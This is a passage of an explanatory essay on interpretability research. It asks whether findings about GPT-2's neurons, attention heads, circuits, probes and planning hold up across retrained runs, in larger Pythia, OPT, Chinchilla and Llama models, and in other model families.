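A layer's 12 attention heads can change places too, and each head has further freedom inside it. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that one can multiply a head's matrix Q by any invertible matrix M, provided that one multiplies K by the transpose of M's inverse:

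(xᵢQM) · (xⱼK(M⁻¹)ᵀ) = (xᵢQ) · (xⱼK)

The attention scores stay the same, so the head does exactly what it did before. Because M can vary continuously, every head has infinitely many equivalent versions. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) restricts M to rotations and uses them to align several trained models before merging them into one.

This doesn't affect what a model does, but it makes comparing two runs weight by weight useless. Researchers instead run the same texts through both models and look for parts that behave alike.

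### Many solutions to one task

Two runs may also learn to compute the answer in different ways. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied a task simple enough to prove how many ways there are. The task uses a bounded Dyck language, which consists of correctly nested brackets of several types, such as "[()]" but not "([)]", with a limit on the depth of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the latest unmatched opening bracket. A programmer would do this with a stack, a list that grows with each opening bracket and shrinks when its partner arrives. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do something similar by attending to the latest unmatched bracket.

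Wen and colleagues considered transformers with two layers, in which the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Let o and c be the vectors it produces for the opening and closing bracket of a matching pair, and let u and v be its vectors for any two closing brackets. Under mild assumptions, the network can predict optimally at every length if and only if

((u − v)Q) · ((o − c)K) = 0

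for all such pairs. A completed pair has no bearing on what comes next, so the contributions of its two brackets have to cancel. The condition makes this possible by requiring the gap between their attention scores to be the same from every closing bracket. Many attention patterns satisfy it. One of them is uniform attention, where the head gives every earlier bracket the same weight, because then all the scores are equal. When the team fixed the attention weights to be uniform and trained the rest of the network, accuracy was above 99%.

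Training does not reliably favour the stack either. The team trained ordinary two-layer networks with one head per layer from 40 random starting points. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but the average squared difference between their attention patterns on a test string was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for pairs of completely random patterns. Inspecting the attention pattern of one network would therefore have revealed little about the other 39.

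These networks are very different from GPT-2, and they had not fully mastered the task, since their accuracy dropped on strings about 16 times longer than those in training. Some of the variation may therefore come from the networks learning different imperfect shortcuts. The variation also depended heavily on the design, and the average difference fell to 0.24 when a fixed first layer passed on only type and depth. The proof shows that networks can predict well with different attention patterns, but how much real language models vary has to be measured.

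### Neurons in five GPT-2 runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked how many individual neurons recur from one Stanford run to the next. They ran 100 million tokens of text through five models that differed only in their seed. For neuron i in the first model and neuron j in another, they calculated the correlation of the two neurons' activations over all the tokens:

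ρ(i, j) = E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

Here v is a neuron's activation on a token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations. A correlation of 1 means the two neurons' activations rise and fall together on every text. For each neuron in the first model, the team kept the highest correlation with any neuron in the other model.

The best of tens of thousands of correlations may be fairly high even if no neuron really matches, so the team needed a baseline. They multiplied the second model's activations in each layer by a random matrix, which is roughly a rotation. Each of the resulting numbers is a mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The mixtures carry the same information as the neurons, but in different units. If neuron i matches one of them as well as it matches any real neuron, there is no reason to say that the second model has the same neuron. The final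 score is the excess correlation,

excess(i) = average over the other runs of [maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ̄(i, j)]

where ρ̄ is the correlation with the mixtures. A neuron whose best matches average 0.80 against a baseline of 0.25 has an excess of 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The difference between the two smaller models surprised the team, and size can't explain it because they are almost equally large. A researcher who had measured only GPT-2 small would have overestimated how common recurring neurons are in the other two models.

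The team acknowledge that the 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary, but neurons with a close match in one run generally had one in all the others, usually at a similar depth. The universal neurons also tended to be easy to describe. Some respond to one letter of the alphabet, others to a preceding comma or to medical text, and one makes the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. Universal neurons are inactive most of the time and have unusually large weights.

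A neuron picked at random from GPT-2 small therefore probably has no close counterpart in another run. Neurons that appear in publications are probably more likely to have one, since researchers tend to write about neurons they can interpret. Even when a neuron doesn't recur, another run could represent the same information through a combination of many neurons, which this measure would count as a failure.

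*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed the five GPT-2 small runs through training. It used 5 million tokens and compared one run with each of the other four separately, so its percentages are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The table gives the average share of neurons that passed.

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
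|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most universal neurons were already present a quarter of the way through training, and over 80% of them still qualified as universal at later checkpoints. In the last two layers, over 90% still qualified, while neurons in layers 3 to 5 gained or lost that status more often. The cut-off matters more than the amount of training, because lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 roughly doubles the share of neurons that count as universal.

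Nandan and colleagues also set neurons' outputs to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing the universal neurons had a large effect, especially in the first layer. They report that removing all the others had very little effect. If that is right, GPT-2 small would make nearly the same predictions without about 95% of its feed-forward neurons, which is hard to believe without a replication. Still, the result suggests that the neurons shared between runs have a disproportionate effect on the model's predictions.

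### Attention heads in retrained models

Circuits consist largely of attention heads, so a published circuit can recur in a new run only if similar heads do. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether heads recur. They trained models with 2, 4 or 8 layers in 24 variants, 50 times each, and GPT-2 small 5 times with each of two training methods.

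The team compared heads by their tables of attention weights a(i, j). The rows and columns are the tokens of the prompt, so they mean the same in every run. The stability of a head h is calculated in four steps:

1. Run one prompt through two models. Treat the table of attention weights for h, and the table for a head k in the same layer of the other model, as two long vectors, and take the cosine of the angle between them.
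2. Repeat this for 100 prompts and average the results to get s(h, k).
3. Do the same for every head k in that layer and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat the comparison with each of the other runs and average these best scores.

For N runs, this gives

S(h) = (1 / (N − 1)) Σₙ maxₖ s(h, k in run n)

For example, if a head's best match scores 0.82 in a second run and 0.74 in a third, its stability across the three runs is 0.78. Step 3 accounts for the arbitrary order of the heads.

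In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and then rose towards the final layer. The dip was deeper in models with more layers. Allowing matches from any layer raised scores slightly, but the dip remained. Most heads had their best match at the same depth, though more of the best matches were in neighbouring layers in the middle of the network.

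A score of 0.70 is a cosine similarity between attention weights, not the share of heads that recur. Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine can't fall below zero, and two heads that both attend mainly to the first token will score close to 1 whatever else they do. Unlike the neuron study, this one does not subtract a baseline for chance matches. Redundancy may also partly explain the high scores in the early layers. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the first and last layers resemble their neighbours, while those in the middle are more distinctive. A head with several near-copies in its own layer is more likely to have a match in another run. The scores also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so their level depends on the test texts. Comparing layers is more informative than looking at any single score.

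Layers with larger query weights (the matrix Q) tended to be less stable, so the team retrained every design with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Stability rose clearly in the 8-layer models and in GPT-2 small, but changed little in shallower models with feed-forward blocks. The models predicted text almost equally well either way, so a setting that hardly affects performance can substantially affect how well a finding about heads replicates. Without OpenAI's exact settings, outsiders can't say how stable GPT-2's heads would be if the company trained it again.

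Bali and colleagues also removed heads one by one to see which ones mattered. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more, although the correlations were small and noisy. If this holds up, the heads that matter most for the output would be among the hardest to find again in another training run, which is a problem for research on circuits.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads in all the designs. The team measured its stability with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between pairs of inputs in one model with those between the same pairs in another. CKA ignores any rotation of the activations, while the score for heads allows only for a change of order and is therefore a stricter test. Because the two scores have no common scale, we can't tell from the scores alone how much more stable the residual stream is.

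### The same time but a different layer

Trott followed one simple type of head, which attends from each token to the one before it, through the training of nine Pythia runs at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The texts were ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is the average attention it gives to the previous token:

R = (1 / (n − 1)) Σᵢ a(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

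A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1. At each of 16 checkpoints, Trott took the highest score of any head in the model.

In every run, this maximum rose steeply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all runs and sizes. The average correlation between two runs' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for different sizes. Any two curves that start low and then rise steeply will correlate strongly, so these correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. Trott also had few checkpoints around and after the rise, so the test could have missed moderate differences in timing.

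The heads' positions varied more. In Pythia-14M, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. A researcher who finds such a head in one run can therefore expect to find one in another, but not necessarily in the same layer. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the experiment does not show whether they all affect the models' predictions in the same way.

### One head or five

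The circuit for names offers a more direct test of function, and this comparison includes OpenAI's own checkpoint. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. If the second "John" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" becomes "Mary", the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". The researchers ran the model on one prompt but replaced the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token with their outputs on the other prompt. The replacement succeeded if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. They looked for the smallest set of heads for which the replacement succeeded on more than 90% of pairs.

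| Model | Training runs | Accuracy on the task | Heads in the smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, OpenAI | 1 | At least 98.9% | 3 |
| GPT-2 small, Stanford | 5 | At least 98.9% | 2 in every run |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 91–99% | 1 in two runs, 2 in four, 3 in three, 5 in one |

He and colleagues tested every head and every pair in the six GPT-2 models, so the difference between two and three heads is not due to an incomplete search. The difference may still be small, because a pair of heads that succeeds 89% of the time fails the test while one that succeeds 91% of the time passes. The five Stanford runs agree with one another and differ only from OpenAI's, which suggests that the data or the settings may matter as well as the seed, but one OpenAI run is too few to tell.

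The differences between the Pythia runs are too large for the cut-off to explain. In one run, a single head was enough to change the answer for 99.4% of pairs, while in another the best single head changed it for 23.6%. A researcher who studied only the first run could reasonably have reported that one head in Pythia-160M does this task. In the second run, the same method would have shown that several heads share the task, although both models can do it.

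The answer also changed within a single run. From step 20,000 on, one Pythia model's accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%, but the success rate of its best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest set of heads the researchers found grew from one to five, changing size twelve times. If OpenAI had stopped training GPT-2 a little earlier or later, the published circuit might have looked different.

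One of the tasks He and colleagues tested was subject-verb agreement with another noun between the subject and the verb, as in the painters sentence. In the ten Pythia runs, their search found sets of two to four heads that could switch the verb between "is" and "are". In every run, a few heads evidently carry the subject's grammatical number to the end of the sentence, but how many heads do this varies.

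### Probes in fifty Pythia runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest test of whether probe results replicate. It added nine training runs to the existing one at each of five model sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters, making fifty in all. Each run's random seed set both the starting weights and how the training texts were shuffled into batches, so the study can't separate their effects.

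The team trained linear probes for seven tasks: parts of speech, grammatical relations, names of people and places, meanings of words, which expressions refer to the same thing, sentiment, and topic. Each probe read a weighted average of all the layers,

h = Σₗ αₗhₗ

and learned the weights αₗ together with its own. To guard against probes that learn the task by themselves, the team used description length, with the untrained network for comparison.

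The results were much the same across seeds. At every size, scores began to rise after about 1,000 steps and levelled off for most tasks by about 10,000 steps (20 billion tokens). Probing just one of the ten runs would usually have led to the right conclusion about how well a linear probe can read these properties from models of that size.

Van der Wal and colleagues write that representations remain similar across seeds, but they compared seeds only by how well the probes performed. They compared the probes' directions only between successive checkpoints of the same run, where the angle between them fell to about 20° late in training. Because each probe averages over the layers, the study does not show that different runs hold the information at the same depth.

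Two of the fifty runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, showed sudden jumps in training error and ended with unusually low accuracy on standard tests. Anyone who picked one of the ten runs of that size at random would have had a one in five chance of getting an outlier. In this case the training records would have revealed the problem, but few developers publish such records.

Runs with the same overall accuracy also disagreed about individual questions. On multiple-choice tests, the team measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa,

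κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

where p is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and q is the share expected by chance. It settled at about 0.5. If two models chose among four answers equally often, q would be 0.25 and a kappa of 0.5 would mean that they agreed on 62.5% of the questions. So it isn't quite true that different runs learn the same function and merely implement it differently. They learn similar functions, and some of the differences inside them may reflect real differences in behaviour.

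### Can a probe move to another run?

The PolyPythias team trained new probes for every run. Reusing one run's probe weights w in another run is a harder test, and McCann (2026) explains in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* why it should fail. McCann ran the same texts through nine runs of Pythia-70M and looked for the rotation that brings one run's activations as close as possible to another's. Such a rotation, like any invertible linear map between two models, would also convert a probe's weights from one model to the other.

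The rotations were as large as one would expect if each run's coordinates were random. A measure of their distance from no rotation averaged 31.99, compared with 32.00 for random rotations of a 512-dimensional space. Two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the original w would be useless in the second model.

The experiments used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild an activation from a few directions chosen from a large set. Each direction ideally stands for one feature of the text. McCann trained one autoencoder on the first run and applied it to the others. From the third layer onwards, it rebuilt their activations worse than if it had always returned the average activation. After the rotation, it explained between 85% and 99% of the variance.

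That recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears, because in a toy model from the same paper, an autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A better test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both runs. The average correlation between runs was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Rotation therefore accounts for part of the difference between runs but leaves much of it unexplained, so McCann's claim that the runs compute the same function in rotated coordinates is too strong.

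McCann also took directions for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one run and added them unchanged to the activations of others. The directions disturbed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they disturbed the original model's. A researcher who used the plural-subject direction from OpenAI's checkpoint to edit a Stanford run might see a large effect and mistake it for a successful replication. Comparing that effect with the effect of random directions of the same length, as the original study did, would help prevent this mistake.

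### Information replicates better than components

In these studies, the information that researchers can read from a model recurs across training runs more reliably than the part of the model that carries it. Training rewards good predictions, so every run on the same data favours models that track, for example, whether a subject is singular or plural. Which neuron or head tracks this affects the predictions much less, and in many cases not at all.

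Probe results replicate better than the neuron results partly because the tests differ. A researcher trains a new probe for each run, and the probe can adapt to any rotation of the activations. The neuron study required one unit in each run to respond to the same texts, and a rotation would destroy that match. Probe results therefore support a weaker claim, but that is a good reason to prefer them for conclusions about more than one checkpoint.

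If the researcher in the painters study repeated it on one of the Stanford runs, a new probe would probably reach an accuracy close to 95%. Layer 6 would be a sensible layer to probe, since Bali and colleagues found the residual stream fairly stable when they compared the same layer across runs. The probe's 768 weights would be different. The heads that bring the information from "painters" to "bridge" would probably differ too, and there might be more or fewer of them. It is harder to predict whether reflecting the activations would still change the verb, because none of these studies repeated that kind of intervention on many runs with a probe trained separately for each.

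Almost all the evidence comes from small models. The largest in the neuron and probe studies have 355 and 410 million parameters, and the models that Bali and colleagues trained 50 times have at most eight layers. It isn't clear whether larger models would vary more or less between runs. The dip in head stability was larger in deeper models, which suggests that circuits will vary more. But Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found the opposite trend in behaviour when they compared the probabilities that different runs assign to the next token. Early in training, the runs' predictions became more alike and then moved apart. They later converged again in larger models, but not in the smallest. Testing this inside larger models requires several full training runs of each model, and few such sets of runs exist. Van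 der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, but its developers had not made the checkpoints public.

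## Do findings from GPT-2 hold in larger models?

GPT-2 XL has nearly thirteen times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and many current models are far larger than either. Extra size could change a finding because a larger model can spread a computation across more heads and neurons, and because it can often do tasks that a smaller one can't. Researchers compare models within one family to separate the effect of size from that of design. The broadest comparisons date from 2023 and 2024 and use Pythia and OPT, which cover a much wider range of sizes than GPT-2.

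### The same steps in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints across 300 billion tokens of training. They used four simple tasks: the names task from GPT-2 small, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, completing a range of years, and subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The keys on the cabinet". For each model and checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

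Every model except the smallest ended up about equally good at the tasks, and models of different sizes learned them after similar amounts of text. Most of the models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, which is about when Trott saw previous-token heads form.

The team examined the names task most closely. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the larger Pythia models arrive at "Mary" in three steps:

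1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. Another group, the S-inhibition heads, uses this to direct attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

To check each step, the team disrupted the attention heads responsible for it and measured the damage as a share of the damage from disrupting every head that could feed into the same place. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, this share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It changed little once the circuit had formed.

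The heads that carried out these steps changed during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, when other heads took over. Circuits in larger models also tended to have more components, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. This is partly expected, because larger models have more components overall. Pythia-160M also lacked the duplicate-token heads that larger models used.

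This is good evidence that a description of a circuit's steps can carry over to a model almost twenty times larger, even though a list of its heads can't. But the detailed comparison covers only the names task. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models could do, which favours stable results, and they acknowledge that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

A small model's circuit can still help researchers find the corresponding heads in a larger one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, put the importance scores of a small model's components in a row vector s and predicted those of a larger model's components as

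ŝ = sW

The matrix W was fitted by running the larger model. Components with high predicted scores mostly kept their normal activations, while the others mostly received activations from a corrupted prompt. Training adjusted W until the output matched that of the undisturbed model.

When a fitted matrix, W, was used to predict circuits in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from those in a 1-billion-parameter one, the predicted circuits scored 0.44 on average for tasks not used to fit W. The score combines faithfulness over many circuit sizes. Circuits predicted with a random matrix scored 0.25, and circuits found directly in the larger model scored 0.38. Comparing 0.44 with 0.38 makes transfer look better than it is, because the direct circuits are a weak standard. For subtraction, they scored no better than circuits predicted with the random matrix. Transfer was weaker between models further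 apart in size, and much weaker for Qwen 2.5.

### How neurons divide the work

An ordinary probe can draw on every neuron in a layer. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited it to k neurons and reduced k from 256 to 1, to see how widely a model spreads each piece of information. They tested more than 100 features of text in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored each probe by

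F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the probe's "yes" verdicts that are correct and R is the share of true cases that it finds. If F1 is still high when k is 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature.

On average, larger models concentrated features in fewer neurons, but the effect of size varied by feature. Some features, such as programming languages and facts about people, had a dedicated neuron only in sufficiently large models. The number of neurons used for parts of speech and compound words changed little with size. For some of the simplest features, the smallest models used the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may split a broad feature into finer ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting online. Other features changed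 with no clear pattern. A researcher who studied only one small model could not tell which of these patterns a feature would follow.

A neuron's counterpart in a larger model can also matter much less. Switching off one neuron that responds to French increased the prediction error on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The effect was about 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 44 times as many neurons.

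In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) extended the comparison to 66 billion parameters using the OPT family. They recorded only whether each feed-forward neuron was active. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were never active across more than 20 million tokens, although some of these may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Larger models also had more neurons that detect a particular word in its various forms, with 5,351 in the largest model.

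Some neurons responded to a token's position whatever the text said. To find them, the team calculated

I = (1/T) Σₚ [fₚ log(fₚ / f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ) / (1 − f))]

where fₚ is how often the neuron is active at position p, f is how often it is active overall, and T is the number of positions. I is zero if position makes no difference, and the team counted a neuron as positional if I was above 0.05. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten neurons switched on and off at regular intervals and together covered every position. Such neurons were common in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters and absent from the larger ones, which tracked position less exactly. A researcher who had studied only the smallest OPT model could have taken this neat system for a general feature of transformers.

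Factors other than size also affected the neurons. The OPT model with 350 million parameters had no inactive neurons, probably because it applies LayerNorm after each block instead of before it. When Voita and colleagues trained their own 125-million-parameter model, the regularly switching neurons were missing after 150,000 training batches but present after 300,000. A difference between models of two sizes may therefore come from training length or design, and comparing several sizes makes such exceptions easier to spot.

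### Circuit analysis in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, one of the company's own models, which has 70 billion parameters. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, in particular how it gets from the correct answer's text to its letter.

Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 heads, so inspecting all 5,120 heads by hand is impractical. But the final residual stream is a sum, so the direct contribution of a component with output f to the vocabulary scores is

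f U / r

where r is a scaling factor from the last normalisation step. Using this formula, the team found 32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks that together supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the correct letter. They then replaced the outputs of these 45 components with outputs from a question with a different answer, and the model mostly gave the other question's letter.

The team found it harder to work out what the heads represent. Some attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. The team could compress the information these heads use to choose a letter into three dimensions without loss, and suspected that it represented something like "second item in the list". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. The heads seem to combine a general representation of list position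 with something specific to the letters A to D.

Methods developed on small models worked on Chinchilla, a much larger model, but the resulting explanation was incomplete. The study doesn't show that GPT-2's circuits recur in Chinchilla, because it examined an ability that small models lack.

### Negative results from models that lack the ability

Lieberum and colleagues also tested two smaller models from the same family. With four options, guessing gives 25%.

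| Model | Correct letter | Correct text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 25% | 27% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 68% | 65% |

If someone had searched the 7B model for heads that pick the correct letter and found none, the result would have been sound for that model. It would not have been evidence against such heads in the 70B model, because the 7B model can't answer multiple-choice questions in the first place. Lieberum and colleagues think the ability appears only in the large model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard. A smaller network might therefore learn it from different data.

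Negative results from GPT-2 small are also informative about larger models only if GPT-2 small can do the relevant task. Otherwise, failing to find a proposed mechanism shows only that a model without the ability lacks the mechanism. If GPT-2 small can do the task and a thorough search finds no sign of the mechanism, it must be using another method, which a larger model might use too.

Positive results are more likely than negative ones to hold in larger models. For example, the larger Pythia models still choose well between "is" and "are", which is some evidence that the plural-subject result holds in them too. But this is only a tendency, and OPT's position neurons are an exception.

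### Weekdays in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one direction to represent them. They grouped similar directions learned by a sparse autoencoder from GPT-2 small, then plotted the activations rebuilt from each group. At layer 7, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. The researchers also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

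Problems such as "Two days from Monday is" tested whether models use the circles. There are 49 such problems for days and 144 for months, so guessing a random day or month would get about 7 and 12 right, respectively.

| Model | Days, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

GPT-2 small was no better than guessing, so Engels and colleagues ran their interventions only on the two larger models. They numbered the days and gave day number α the point

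(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

on a circle, then trained a linear probe to predict this point from the activation. To change Monday to Thursday, say, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and set everything else about it to the average over all problems. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a Thursday problem.

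The GPT-2 result therefore shows that a small transformer can arrange weekdays in a circle, but not that it uses the circle for anything. The circle may help with an easier task, such as continuing a list of days, but the arithmetic test can't show this. Larger models were needed to test the idea that came from GPT-2.

Later work has narrowed the conclusion for larger models as well. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which also represents months in a circle. To find the month six months after August, the model adds six and eight to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to February, rather than going round a circle of twelve. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because moving August to another point on the circle would change the number that enters the sum, and therefore the answer,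 whichever way the model adds.

The circle may not be continuous either. Engels and colleagues had seen phrases such as "very late on Monday" move Mistral's activation towards Tuesday, which suggested that points between the days stand for times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days, and moved an activation a along it by setting

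a′ = a + σ(u) − c

where σ(u) is a point on the curve and c is the average for the day in the prompt. In Llama, moving at a constant speed in an early layer had little effect near each day and a large effect between days, as if the model switched between seven separate states. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour that Llama predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction off the circle moved it by one to two hours.

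The main finding in GPT-2 XL also held in the larger models, Llama and Mistral. All three were least sensitive to changes at the seven days. In Llama and Mistral, this was true for changes in every direction tested, while in GPT-2 XL it was clearest for movement along the curve.

### Preparing for future tokens

Researchers can use a probe to predict, to some extent, both the next token and later ones from an activation. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) consider two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* A model may compute information now because it will be useful later, which they call pre-caching. Or the information useful for the next token may happen to be useful later as well, which they call breadcrumbs.

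Ordinary training encourages both. Let ℓⱼ be the prediction error at position j, and let ∇ᵢ be the derivative with respect to the weights as the model uses them at position i. Training follows the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇ᵢℓⱼ, for j ≥ i

so the computation at each position also adapts to reduce errors at later positions. In what Wu and colleagues call myopic training, they keep only the terms with j = i. The resulting model can still read earlier activations, but training never rewards it for preparing them.

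Ordinary transformers did well on an artificial task that requires preparation, while myopic ones failed almost completely, so transformers can learn pre-caching. The next experiments, on natural text, used models with the design of GPT-2 small trained from scratch rather than OpenAI's checkpoint.

| Model | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
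| No information from earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model's error was only 0.12 higher than the ordinary model's, and it kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier tokens. In another test, a model trained only to predict the next token could read the ordinary model's earlier activations. Its error was 3.26, about 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model gives up little accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones. At this size, most of the effect comes from breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the current token that also help predict later ones.

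Myopic training reduced performance more in larger Pythia models, across sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the team considers the reduction non-negligible in the largest. However, they started from released checkpoints instead of training from scratch, so part of the difference between sizes may reflect how well each adapts to a new training method. The training sequences were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for a model to prepare for distant tokens.

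Two studies from 2026 looked for planning in larger models, using stricter tests. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must choose "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. In the cases where the 14-billion-parameter model failed, strengthening its internal features for the planned word made "an" more likely. The same intervention worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often failed on their own, so the mechanism seems to exist in part before the ability is reliable.

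*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used rhyming couplets to compare the information probes can read from a model with the information the model uses. Linear probes were trained on the line break after the first line to predict the last word of the second. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, these probes clearly outperformed probes on the first word of the new line. In Gemma, this advantage rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

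They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the new lines switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, almost none did, because these models kept taking the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line. The Gemma figure is imprecise because it comes from five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with the other two models is large. The probe result therefore held in all three large models, but the intervention worked only in Gemma, the smallest of the three.

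Researchers disagree about the model size at which planning begins. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports some planning for rhymes even in the smallest models it tested, though less than in larger ones. Hanna and Ameisen found that even the larger models they tested seldom chose the earlier words of a line to lead up to its rhyme. The answer depends on the task and on how much evidence a researcher requires before calling something a plan. The weak pre-caching at GPT-2's size is poor evidence that larger language models don't plan.

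### From GPT-2 to frontier models

GPT-2 small is far less capable than the best models of late 2026. Chinchilla, which is several years old, already had about 560 times as many parameters. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish their sizes, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio for current ones. According to Shao and colleagues, most research that looks for circuits directly uses models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the gap affects most of that research, not only work on GPT-2.

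Current models differ from GPT-2 in training as well as size. GPT-2 learned only to predict the next token of web pages. Developers train current models further to follow instructions, refuse some requests and solve problems by writing out chains of reasoning, which can be much longer than the 1,024 tokens GPT-2 can process. Shao and colleagues cite evidence that further training often strengthens existing mechanisms instead of replacing them, which gives some hope that findings about basic grammar will hold. There is much less reason to expect findings from GPT-2 to explain how a model checks its own reasoning or decides to refuse a request, since GPT-2 does neither.

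Outsiders also can't test most of these models, because probing requires activations and companies that keep their weights closed normally let customers see only the model's output. Probing and intervention studies of such models therefore come from the developers, as with Chinchilla and Anthropic's work on Claude. Others can only look for the same result in models with open weights. Ma and Rui did this for a finding from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the plan for a rhyme also moved to the line break. Among the largest models they tested, they confirmed it only in Gemma.

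For the plural-subject result, an outsider could check whether a closed model writes "were" after "The painters near the old bridge". It almost certainly would, but that wouldn't show that it represents the subject's number as GPT-2 does, because a model that represented number in a completely different way would also write "were".

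## Do findings from GPT-2 hold in other model families?

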